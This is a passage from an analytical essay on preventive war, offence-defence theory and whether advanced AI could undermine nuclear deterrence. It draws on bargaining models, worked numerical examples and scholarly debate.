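Powell also describes how war can occur without a shift in power, because a state may prefer fighting one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorial government. In Powell's model, at least one of two very patient states prefers war if the fraction of resources that war destroys is smaller than the fraction they spend on defence. A technology that forced a state to keep rebuilding its deterrent could therefore make war more attractive even if the deterrent never failed.

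### What changes when a deterrent breaks

A numerical example shows how nuclear weapons affect the calculation. It uses the set-up of Slantchev (2014), in *Rationalist Theories of War*, where two states bargain twice and a war on either occasion settles the dispute for good. The stake is worth 1 in each period, and payoffs in both periods count equally. The declining state would win a war with probability 0.9 today but only 0.2 tomorrow.

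If the declining state attacks today, it has a 0.9 chance of holding the stake in both periods. This is worth 1.8, minus its cost of war, c.

If the declining state keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole stake today, which is worth 1. In a war tomorrow, its rival would win with probability 0.8, but the declining state could still inflict harm k on it. War would therefore be worth 0.8 − k to the rival, which would accept no less in a bargain. This leaves the declining state at most 0.2 + k tomorrow, and never more than the whole stake.

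| Situation | c | k | Attack today | Best possible peace | Does attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The deterrent survives | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.0 | No |
| The deterrent breaks, and the rival can do little harm today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Yes |
| The deterrent breaks, but the rival can already retaliate with nuclear weapons | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | No |

The declining state's chance of victory falls from 0.9 to 0.2 in every row. In the first row it has no need to attack, because it could still do so much damage tomorrow that its rival would gain nothing from a war. It gains a motive to attack when it is about to lose that ability. In the last row it has the same motive, but the rival's existing nuclear weapons make an attack too damaging to the declining state.

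For any k up to 0.8, attacking is worthwhile if c + k is less than 0.6. If an attack would cost 0.1, the deterrent could therefore lose more than a third of its force, falling from 0.8 to just above 0.5, before attacking became worthwhile. If the deterrent were going to fall to 0.1, a cost of 0.5 would be enough to restrain the attacker. Retaliation does not have to be certain to have this effect. If it would do the attacker harm equal to five times the stake in a period, a 10% chance of it would by itself contribute 0.5 to c + k.

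The declining state would probably have to decide before anyone knew whether the technology worked. Suppose the technology has probability q of cutting k from 0.8 to 0.1. Peace is then worth at most 2.0 − 0.7q to the state. An attack that costs 0.1 is better than peace once q is above about 0.43, but an attack that costs 1 is worse than peace even if the technology is certain to break the deterrent. How likely any technology is to do this is a separate question, which Fearon considered for AGI in a 2025 essay.

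The peace values in the table assume that the declining state gets the best terms its rival could credibly offer. The second row's result would also hold under worse terms, since they would only strengthen the case for attack. The third row's result would hold even if the declining state got nothing tomorrow, because the whole stake today is worth more than the 0.8 from attacking. The first row's result depends more on the assumption, because peace beats attack there only if the declining state gets at least 0.7 tomorrow. That is plausible if the declining state already holds the disputed territory and its rival would have to start a war to take it. It is less plausible if, as in Fearon's model, the rival can seize the territory and leave the declining state to choose between losing it and starting a ruinous war.

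Other work supports the idea that a high cost of war restrains states. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model and finds that when a large power shift is coming, states can avoid war only if it would cost the declining state enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reaches a similar judgement without a model, arguing that a state is unlikely to go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless.

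A limited strike or an act of sabotage would probably cost the attacker less than a full war, which moves the calculation back towards the second row, but it would also achieve less. The figure of 1.8 assumes that the attack settles the dispute in both periods. If the rival could rebuild by the second period, the attacker would get much less.

### Divided governments, unknown odds and survival

These models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Powell shows how a war can start when this is false. Suppose a faction in power would be more likely to stay there if it won a war. The faction may choose to fight even though the country as a whole would be better off with a settlement, because its domestic opponents cannot credibly promise it a larger share of the gains from peace.

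The states in the example also know the odds, but real governments would have to guess at both the 0.2 and k. Fearon holds that fully rational leaders with the same information should agree about who would win, but he accepts that military analysts may reach different conclusions about the effect of a new technology because the world is so complex. Governments may also fail to take the technology seriously. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction for lack of concrete evidence, which would make preventive war less likely whether or not the danger was real.

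Secrecy makes the odds still harder to know. In 1950 the United States looked for signs that China would intervene in the Korean War, found none, and invaded North Korea. China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers there. Slantchev argues that China could have deterred the invasion by revealing these soldiers, but that doing so would have exposed them to American air power. A state with a promising but vulnerable weapons project might also prefer to hide it. The simple model leaves out secrecy, but Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have built one in which a state can invest in weapons secretly.

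The models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will avoid war, because peace allows them to keep growing stronger. In *An Economic Theory of War*, Monteiro and Debs (2018) object that Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War. This objection is weaker if, as Copeland argues, Japan's leaders foresaw decline, but then the model's prediction depends on whether historians classify the state as rising or declining.

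The models treat survival as something states can divide, which is their most serious simplification for a state that fears for its deterrent. Fearon thinks that states can in principle divide almost any stake by paying money, linking it to other issues or taking turns. Powell adds that for a truly indivisible stake, they could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result, especially if the stake was its own existence.

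In the example, a state whose deterrent has broken still gets up to 0.3 of the stake tomorrow, as if it could keep 30% of its independence. If a share that small meant conquest, and so was worth nothing, peace would be worth only 1, and attacking would be better than peace at any cost below 0.8 rather than 0.5. But a nuclear war might also destroy the state that started it, and the model can compare conquest with destruction only if someone first assigns a value to each.

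## The balance between offence and defence

In the bargaining models, the modeller chooses the odds of victory and the costs of war. Offence–defence theory tries to explain what determines them. Its main claim is that technology and geography make attack easier in some periods and places than in others, and that war is more likely where attack is easy. This bears on preventive war because a new weapon may change how much any state can gain by attacking, as well as strengthening the state that invents it.

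The offence–defence balance is how easy it is to take what another state holds compared with defending it. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann express it as the cost of the forces an attacker would need to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million of forces to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3:1. A lower ratio means that attack is easier. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, instead measures how much higher a state's expected payoff is from attacking a rival than from defending against that rival's attack. Anything that raises this difference while both sides' forces stay the same tips the balance towards offence. A sea between two countries lowers the difference and so favours defence.

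Neither definition is about whether a particular state would win. Many scholars hold that tanks favoured offence in the 1930s, but that defence had the advantage between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in the 1970s and 1980s, when both sides had tanks and knew how to use them. Fearon suggests that if every army had understood tanks in the 1930s, defence might have had the advantage then too. In that case, tanks shifted the balance of power towards Germany rather than the balance between offence and defence. By the same reasoning, the only state with a powerful AI system could threaten its rivals even if the same system would favour defenders once every state had it.

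### Three meanings of offensive advantage

Writers use "offensive advantage" to mean better odds for whoever attacks, smaller losses for the attacker, or more extreme outcomes. Only better odds create the commitment problem that Fearon uses to explain pre-emption. If the odds do not depend on who attacks, the two sides' chances of winning add up to 1, so both sides would prefer some division of what is in dispute to attacking, as long as attacking brings some loss, however small.

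More extreme outcomes may even discourage war. Suppose two equal states have ten provinces each. If defence is strong, a war gives each state an even chance of gaining or losing one province. If offence is strong, it gives each an even chance of gaining ten provinces or losing all ten of its own. The average change is zero in both cases. But leaders who care most about survival might value gaining ten provinces at 10 and losing their whole country at −50. War when offence is strong is then worth −20 to each side, before counting the lives and money lost in fighting, so both would accept worse terms to avoid it.

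In *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024) also question the idea that easier attack is always worse. In their model, two states choose how heavily to arm and then whether to attack. States do best when defence is very strong, because a small arsenal is enough to deter attack. They do worst when offence has a moderate advantage, because they must arm heavily and the wars that occur are large. When offence is very strong, war is likely but tends to be smaller, quicker and cheaper.

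### Jervis's four worlds

Robert Jervis gave the theory its best-known form in 1978. He divided the balance into two questions. The first, which mainly affects arms races, is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second, which mainly affects crises, is whether it is better to strike first with existing forces or to absorb the enemy's blow.

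Jervis added a second variable, whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it buys. Combining the two variables produces four possible worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **States cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous: even peaceful states behave like aggressors | A security dilemma, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies |
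| **States can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression may pay; offensive purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought that most of history resembled the world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive forces look alike. Attacking fortifications is hard, but the mobile armies that support them can also invade. Europe before the First World War came closest to the doubly dangerous world, in which offence has the advantage and the two kinds of forces look alike.

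AI probably belongs with the cases where states cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, observe that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. A government therefore learns little about a rival's intentions from seeing it build a new data centre.

### Does easy conquest cause war?

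In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. He uses "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual, since it is almost never easier than defence. He lists ten ways in which easy conquest leads to war. For example, states may be tempted to seize a weak neighbour, and even those that want only security may expand to reach defensible borders or fiercely resist a neighbour's small gains because small gains lead to larger ones. Governments also become more secretive, arm faster and trust agreements less. Van Evera thinks a mistaken belief that conquest is easy has the same effects.

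Fearon, by contrast, finds that European wars were more frequent when defence was stronger. He judges the balance by the wars themselves. Long wars of attrition between roughly equal opponents suggest that defence was strong, and short wars with decisive battles suggest that offence was. By this measure, defence was stronger between 1648 and 1789 than between 1815 and 1914, but the earlier period had more frequent and, on average, bloodier wars. Fearon argues that wars became less frequent because their outcomes became more extreme. Eighteenth-century rulers could fight over border provinces with little fear of losing their thrones, but after Napoleon and the rise of the mass army, a war was more likely to put the regime at risk.

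This measure is limited because it covers only wars that took place. If nineteenth-century governments fought only when they expected a quick victory, their wars would look decisive even if attack was usually difficult. Fearon also acknowledges evidence for the standard view. States that share a border have fought each other much more often than distant states, and the major powers have avoided war with each other since the arrival of nuclear weapons, which he counts as favouring defence.

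Van Evera accepts that Fearon's argument is logically sound, but replies that very few policymakers have ever treated easy conquest as a reason for caution. He tests his own theory on ancient China and on Europe and the United States since 1789, and finds that the offence-defence balance had marked effects and that beliefs about it had even larger ones.

However, Van Evera counts defensive alliances, and the willingness of outside powers to resist an aggressor, as part of the balance. Fearon objected to this in an earlier version of the European test. He argued that nearly all of the test's explanatory power came from British and German diplomacy, and that it is close to a tautology to say defensive diplomacy causes peace. *Offense-defense theory*, a statistical study of wars and lesser military disputes, also casts doubt on whether shifts in the balance strongly affect the likelihood of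 conflict. Anyone who expects a new technology to cause war just because it helps attackers therefore relies on a disputed theory.

### Technology and how armies use it

Some critics doubt that technology determines the balance. *Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber, 2000) examines railways, the revolution in artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons, and concludes that technology only occasionally favours offence or defence. Unlike Van Evera, Lieber finds that perceptions of a technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war.

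Stephen Biddle puts more weight on skill. Biddle (2001), in *Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory*, notes that scholars have used the balance to explain many things, from alliances to the origins of the First World War. *Military Power*, a later book, argues that "force employment", the doctrine by which an army uses its forces in battle, matters as much as the size of the forces and the sophistication of their weapons. On this view, the same weapons may produce a breakthrough against one army and a stalemate against another.

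Germany's conquest of France in 1940 shows why the balance is hard to judge from weapons alone. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that the German plan depended on deceiving the Allies about where the main attack would come. If French and British generals had understood the plan sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and encircled the attacking army.

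Glaser and Kaufmann would reply that this confuses skill with the balance. They define the balance on the assumption that both sides use the available technology as well as they can, so one army's superior doctrine counts as part of its power. Jonathan Shimshoni argued that creative commanders can nearly always engineer an advantage for the attacker, and Fearon similarly replies that defenders can be creative too. But to predict what governments will do, Fearon would drop the assumption that both sides use technology as well as they can, because governments act on the doctrines they have.

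The reply by Glaser and Kaufmann successfully defends the concept but makes it less useful for new technologies, because nobody knows the best way to use a weapon that armies have barely tried. Estimates of how such a weapon affects the balance are bound to be speculative.

### Real and believed advantage in 1914

The First World War is the standard case of leaders misjudging the balance. Bismarck's wars had been quick and decisive, with fairly low losses, and many Europeans expected the next war to be the same. Governments recruited allies in advance, raised military spending and thought that whoever moved first could disrupt the enemy's mobilisation. Trenches and machine guns then gave defenders an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thought that if the armies had known how strong defence was, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of the enemy's. Van Evera and Jack Snyder blame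 the misjudgement on a "cult of the offensive", a faith in attack that persisted despite the technology.

The same governments behaved differently at sea than on land during the crisis, because at sea they did not believe in the offensive. Admirals knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made it impossible to attack an enemy fleet in its harbours. Jervis notes that each navy therefore began the war by preparing to defend itself.

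Still, a belief that attack was easy may not have caused the war. Scott Sagan argues that alliances required offensive plans, regardless of what generals thought about machine guns. France could not help Russia, nor could Russia help Serbia, by staying behind its own border. Fearon adds that leaders did not worry about losing the advantage of striking first until late in the crisis, and that they weighed this worry against political reasons for not striking first until the end. He argues that so little room for a settlement remained that a few mobilisations were enough to commit both sides.

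Fearon also objects that scholars used 1914 both to develop the theory and as its main test, so the theory was bound to fit. Lieber's book *War and the Engineers* uses newly available archives to challenge common beliefs about the case. The case is strong evidence that the real balance may not restrain governments that misjudge it, but much weaker evidence that faith in the offensive made governments fight in 1914.

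### An easy attack is not a reason to hurry

If attack is easy this year and will be just as easy in ten years, a state may be tempted to attack at any time. It may also fear that its rival will strike first, which is a motive for pre-emption. But it has no preventive motive unless it expects its position to get worse.

The balance between offence and defence affects how much a given decline matters. Van Evera imagines two states whose ratio of forces changes from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to conquer it, neither state could conquer the other before or after the change, so the declining state can tolerate the shift. If the attacker needs only one and a half times as many, the declining state could conquer its rival today but could be conquered by it later. Strong defences also make a preventive war more likely to fail.

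An expected shift towards defence could give a government planning a conquest reason to attack before its victim's defences improved, although *Striking First* would class this as opportunistic aggression.

### Why more investment can reverse the balance

Most versions of the theory treat the balance as fixed for a given technology. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that it can change as both sides invest more, often favouring attackers at first and defenders later.

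One of their models concerns "zero days", software flaws that the defender has not found. Suppose a system has N flaws, and the two sides search independently. The attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds and repairs D. On average, the defender will have missed a fraction (N − D)/N of the attacker's discoveries, which leaves the attacker with

A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. When the defender has found nearly everything, the attacker has little left to exploit.

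Their model of a ground invasion works in a similar way. A border has ten points, and each side can place at most one unit of force at each. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. The attacker needs more than twice the defender's force at a point to break through. The table applies both models to two sides that invest equally.

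| Investment by each side | Usable flaws left to the attacker, out of 10 | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The reversal depends on whether the defender can cover every line of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in each other's way. If the ship fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor works 80% of the time, an average of two missiles get through in an attack of ten, and twenty in an attack of a hundred. Defensive drones might do better, because they could coordinate, hover in place and attack several targets in turn.

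AI matters to this argument because it can greatly increase how many flaws each side finds and how many machines it deploys. In software, defenders should eventually benefit if they can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones. They would benefit sooner if both sides' AI tools tended to find the same flaws. But the models do not show how long attackers would have the advantage first, and a government that felt exposed during that period might act before it ended.

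### Where AI may help attackers and defenders

Predictions about AI differ by type of conflict. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that by 2027 AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks and will dramatically lower the barriers to cyber warfare and biological weapons. In the same collection, Fearon expects AGI to make biological and chemical weapons available to more individuals and small groups. Wider access to these weapons would help attackers, but it would help terrorists more than great powers. It gives one state little reason to attack another, and Fearon thinks the United States and China could have a common interest in preventing it.

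Weisiger agrees that cyber conflict is where AGI is most likely to outperform people, but he expects the gains to be limited. States already protect critical systems, for instance by keeping them physically disconnected from other networks. Russia had every reason to use its full cyber arsenal against Ukraine but did not disable Ukrainian society.

Weisiger expects prepared defences on land to remain very hard to break. Modern firepower destroys forces that mass for an attack, while defenders can disperse, hide and give up territory to gain time. He thinks advanced AI would make well-supplied defensive positions even stronger. Swarms of fast drones could help attackers at first, but in Ukraine both sides have answered drones with jamming and netting. Fearon doubts that AGI would make a state much better at taking large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival. He adds that even a brilliant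 design for a drone swarm would require factories, production processes and thousands of decisions before an army could use it. These delays would slow a shift in power and give the rival time to respond.

Past trends offer limited reassurance about how AI will affect the balance between offence and defence. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* reports Maxwell Tabarrok's argument that attackers and defenders have both become far more capable in cybersecurity and biosecurity over the last century without much change in the balance, and that AI may follow the same pattern. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths in conflict, one of the trends cited in this debate, do not measure the balance, because they also depend on how often governments choose to fight.

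If AI does strengthen defence on the ground and attack in cyberspace, it would make preventive wars of conquest less attractive but might make limited preventive attacks more so. A declining state would have less reason to fear invasion and less hope of stopping its rival by invading, but it might find it easier to sabotage the rival's AI project with a cyberattack.

*How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, divides the problem of offence and defence into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. It does not give a single verdict on offence and defence. It provisionally advises the US military to look for ways to use AI that exploit mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission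 command", in which commanders set goals and subordinates decide how to achieve them. The emphasis on deception suggests that AI need not make forces easier to find, which matters especially for nuclear deterrents that survive by hiding.

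## Whether a technology could break nuclear deterrence

In the bargaining models, a state has a strong motive to attack early if it expects to lose its ability to retaliate. The risk of such an attack therefore depends heavily on whether any technology could take that ability away. An attacker would have to expect so little retaliation that it could accept the damage, and being able to destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons would not be enough to ensure that.

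In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways an attacker could break nuclear deterrence. It could destroy the rival's entire arsenal at once, which strategists call a "splendid" first strike. It could disable nuclear command, control and communications, the networks through which leaders order retaliation. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever the rival fired back. An attacker could also combine these methods. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) points out that the better an attacker's missile defences are, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

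### Why a 99% success rate is not enough

Suppose a state has 100 nuclear weapons in different places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying any one of them. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. That leaves a 63% chance that at least one weapon survives.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number of survivors | Chance that at least one survives |
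|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | More than 99.9% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

An attacker knows where a missile silo is, so it can raise its chance of destroying the silo by firing several warheads. If each warhead has an 80% chance of success, three have a 99.2% chance between them. Extra warheads help much less against a submarine if the attacker is wrong about its location.

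Missile defence also improves the attacker's odds. If it stopped 90% of the weapons that survived, the 63% chance of retaliation would fall to about 10%. But Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. If one submarine escaped with a full load, about 20 warheads would get through the same defence.

The calculation changes if failures have a common cause. In the extreme case, either every attack works or none does. A 99% success rate then leaves only a 1% chance that anything survives, but if the attacks fail, the attacker faces all 100 weapons. With independent failures, it would rarely face more than three. Although the average number of survivors is one in both cases, an attacker that could bear to lose one city but not a hundred might prefer independent failures.

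If every strike depends on the same assumption, doubt about that assumption can also limit the attacker's confidence, however good its weapons are. Suppose the attacker has a 99.99% chance of destroying each weapon, but only if its sensors can tell real launchers from decoys. If there is a 10% chance that the sensors cannot, and some weapons would then survive, the chance of destroying every weapon is about 89%, and more warheads could not raise it above 90%.

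Strategists disagree about how close to perfect a strike must be to break deterrence. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's arsenal would mean little, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Winter-Levy considers how much damage a country would accept a political question that technology cannot settle. Partial advances in finding and destroying weapons are more worrying if leaders would accept some damage.

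### Accuracy and sensing before AI

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that technology was already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities. States have protected their weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, and by concealing them. Lieber and Press argue that more accurate missiles have undercut hardening and better remote sensing has undercut concealment. They conclude from their models and other evidence that disarming strikes are becoming possible where they once were not.

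Accuracy also lets an attacker use smaller warheads. Pimpale, who draws on this research, estimates that a strike on nuclear forces might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken leaders' moral reluctance to order one. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that the same advances threaten command systems in particular.

Lieber and Press think this helps explain why nuclear powers have kept competing for security, which is hard to understand if second-strike forces make them safe, as Waltz believed. In their view, deterrence is neither automatic nor permanent. They recommend that the United States improve its counterforce capabilities and avoid reducing its arsenal.

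Other analysts think hiding a submarine is still much easier than finding one. Radar barely penetrates seawater, the ocean distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. Winter-Levy cites Tom Stefanick's judgement that missile submarines will remain reliable for at least the next 20 years. The US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, partly because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. But it was never good enough to make a splendid first strike possible.

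Missiles on trucks are probably more exposed. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could use them to narrow the search for the missiles. Lalwani replies that the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads and dummy launchers. Thomas MacDonald has analysed some of these countermeasures.

Lieber and Press could be right about the trend even if large arsenals remain secure. States with few weapons should worry most. An attacker with a 99% chance of destroying each weapon has only a 37% chance of destroying all of them in an arsenal of 100, but a 90% chance in an arsenal of ten.

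### What superintelligence might add

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), thinks superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also think superintelligence could remove a rival's ability to retaliate. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites both works for the claim that the only state with powerful AI might gain a decisive strategic advantage, but calls the capabilities involved speculative.

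Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether a technology could break nuclear deterrence. They point out that nuclear weapons rely on old and fairly simple technology, and that an attacker cannot hack them directly because they are not on a network. An attacker might still hack the systems that transmit launch orders. They think the most common mistake people make about AI is underestimating how much it could change the world, and the second most common is imagining an AI that can do anything.

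Pimpale's argument is more specific and does not require superintelligence. In Pimpale's view, the high cost of countering nuclear arsenals has protected them more than physical limits have. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford satellites and underwater drones to track submarines, as well as tens of thousands of missile interceptors in orbit. Its rival could build more missiles, but each might cost the rival more to build than it would cost the leader to counter.

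Pimpale's figures do not quite support this. In the main example, a missile costs $1 million, and the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold fall would only make an interceptor as expensive as a missile, and even that looks ambitious. At the two space-launch companies Pimpale examines, research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from cheaper manufacturing and components. Pimpale expects some of this, because certain satellite parts cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware.

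Still, Pimpale has identified a weakness in the usual reassurance that the defender can always respond more cheaply than the attacker can advance. That claim is plausible for nets and decoys but less certain for new submarines.

### Fearon's reply

Fearon gives the fullest argument that AGI will leave nuclear deterrence intact. In "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", an essay in Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI could break deterrence only by enabling a reliable disarming strike or a near-perfect defence, and that neither is likely. He uses "AGI" to include superintelligence.

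Fearon begins by objecting to what he calls "AGI Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. Someone can always imagine an AGI that defeats a proposed defence, and if every imagined capability counts, nobody can assess any policy. Fearon therefore looks for things that even a superintelligence would find impossible or difficult.

An AGI could not predict a choice made at random. If a general privately flips a coin to choose between two plans, the AGI, however intelligent, will lack the physical details it needs to calculate how the coin will land. A navy could choose its submarines' patrol routes in the same way.

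Missing information limits other predictions too. Fearon doubts that AGI could predict whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day next year, because the outcome depends on too many small interactions that nobody has measured. The outcome of a disarming strike also depends on many details, including the condition of thousands of the attacker's own components.

The attacker also could not test the operation. An air traffic system can improve because it runs every day, but a country cannot rehearse destroying another country's arsenal. It would have to rely on simulations, and Fearon thinks it would be very hard to tell whether an AGI's forecast was better than a human one or badly misleading. This is probably his best point, because even with a more intelligent system, a president would have to risk the country's cities on a probability that nobody had been able to check.

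Decoys make the attacker's task harder still. The defender can add dummy launchers or false submarine noises, and the attacker has to recognise each decoy as fake or destroy it. Missiles can also release decoys alongside their real warheads to help them get past missile defences.

Even perfect missile defence would not stop every nuclear weapon. Fearon notes that states could deliver weapons by undersea vehicle or hide them near their targets in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it fears American missile defences.

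The remaining possibility is an attack on command systems. States already separate ("air-gap") these systems from outside networks to a considerable degree, and Fearon thinks they could do it more rigorously. He suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes for messages that must travel by radio. He adds that any disruption would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. The disruption might not even prevent retaliation. British submarines carry sealed letters that may instruct their commanders to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. During the Cold War the Soviet Union had a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, which Winter-Levy says could retaliate automatically if an attack killed the country's leaders.

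Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AGI could control the minds of a rival's leaders or officers. He doubts that nuclear weapons would be anyone's main worry in that case.

### How well the reply holds up

Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, makes a stronger claim than Fearon. To find every weapon, an attacker would have to combine reports from many imperfect sensors into one accurate picture, which is called sensor fusion. Geist argues that the version required for a splendid first strike may be computationally intractable, meaning that no computer, however advanced, could solve it in a usable time. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. His caution seems right, since a problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in the cases that matter. But an attacker relying on an approximation would have trouble confirming that it had found every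 weapon.

Geist also argues that AI could help the side that is hiding by acting as a "fog of war machine" that improves deception more than detection, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*. This argument is harder to rebut than the one about computation, because the defender would be actively trying to fool the attacker's sensors. It would be weaker if only the attacker had advanced AI, although the defender could still use nets and dummy launchers.

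Fearon's confidence in encrypted communications has held up less well. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. The companies said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and that the weaknesses did not affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind meant to withstand quantum computers.

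The statement does not mention nuclear forces, and it is not evidence that anyone can read or forge a launch order. But the US government treated cryptography as a military problem as well as a civilian one. The National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems, which include military command and control and weapons equipment, to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

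The discovery threatens only one of the two protections that Fearon proposed. Much encryption is safe only as long as nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem, and AI has become very good at mathematics. A printed table of random codes does not depend on such a problem if the sender and receiver keep it secret and use each code once. Spies could steal the table, but better mathematics would not help them guess the codes. States can therefore probably protect a short launch order this way, but they would find it harder to protect the constant flow of early-warning data.

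Post-quantum cryptography may have weaknesses too. MeriTalk also reports that in November 2026 Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind two of the post-quantum standards, though experts said it fell far short of breaking either. OpenAI and Anthropic reported the weaknesses they found, but a government that found a practical attack might keep it secret.

### How long a gap might last

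Replacing vulnerable equipment takes years. ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that older equipment that cannot run them is due to be phased out by 2030. The War Department has called for quantum-resistant cryptography on its high-impact systems by 2030 and across the wider force by 2031. As a stopgap, the NSA advises operators to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once, according to CBS News's *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, which is close to what Fearon recommends.

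The delay matters because much of Fearon's reply describes countermeasures a threatened state could take, and its deterrent might be exposed until it takes them. Suppose an attacker needs *a* months to turn a breakthrough into a working capability, while the defender needs *n* months to notice the breakthrough and then *r* months to respond. The deterrent could be exposed for *n* + *r* − *a* months, if that number is positive.

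Whether a technology could break nuclear deterrence depends greatly on the kind of breakthrough. Better software that finds launchers in images the attacker already collects might be ready in 6 months. If the defender takes 12 months to notice and another 36 to respond, the attacker has an advantage for 42 months. A new fleet of satellites might take 60 months to build, and the defender might notice after 6. If its response again took 36 months, it would finish 18 months before the satellites were ready. Winter-Levy also distinguishes software improvements, which a rival may not see, from large construction projects, which it can see and respond to.

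To use such a gap, an attacker would have to know that it existed, trust an untested system and act before the defender caught up. Winter-Levy expects testing, military planning and political approval to lag behind the technology, even if AI progressed from below human ability to far above it within months. Lalwani nevertheless says that such rapid progress could change the conclusion about deterrence. The argument that a defender could still retaliate is therefore much stronger for slow or visible advances than for fast and hidden ones.

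### Whether one state could dominate

A decisive strategic advantage would require more than finding a rival's weapons. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that technical conditions make it unlikely that a state would gain such an advantage by being the only one with powerful AI.

If nuclear deterrence holds, even an enormous economic and military lead would have limits. In Kreps and colleagues, Fearon compares conflicts before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, and American pressure has not stopped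 it from developing them.

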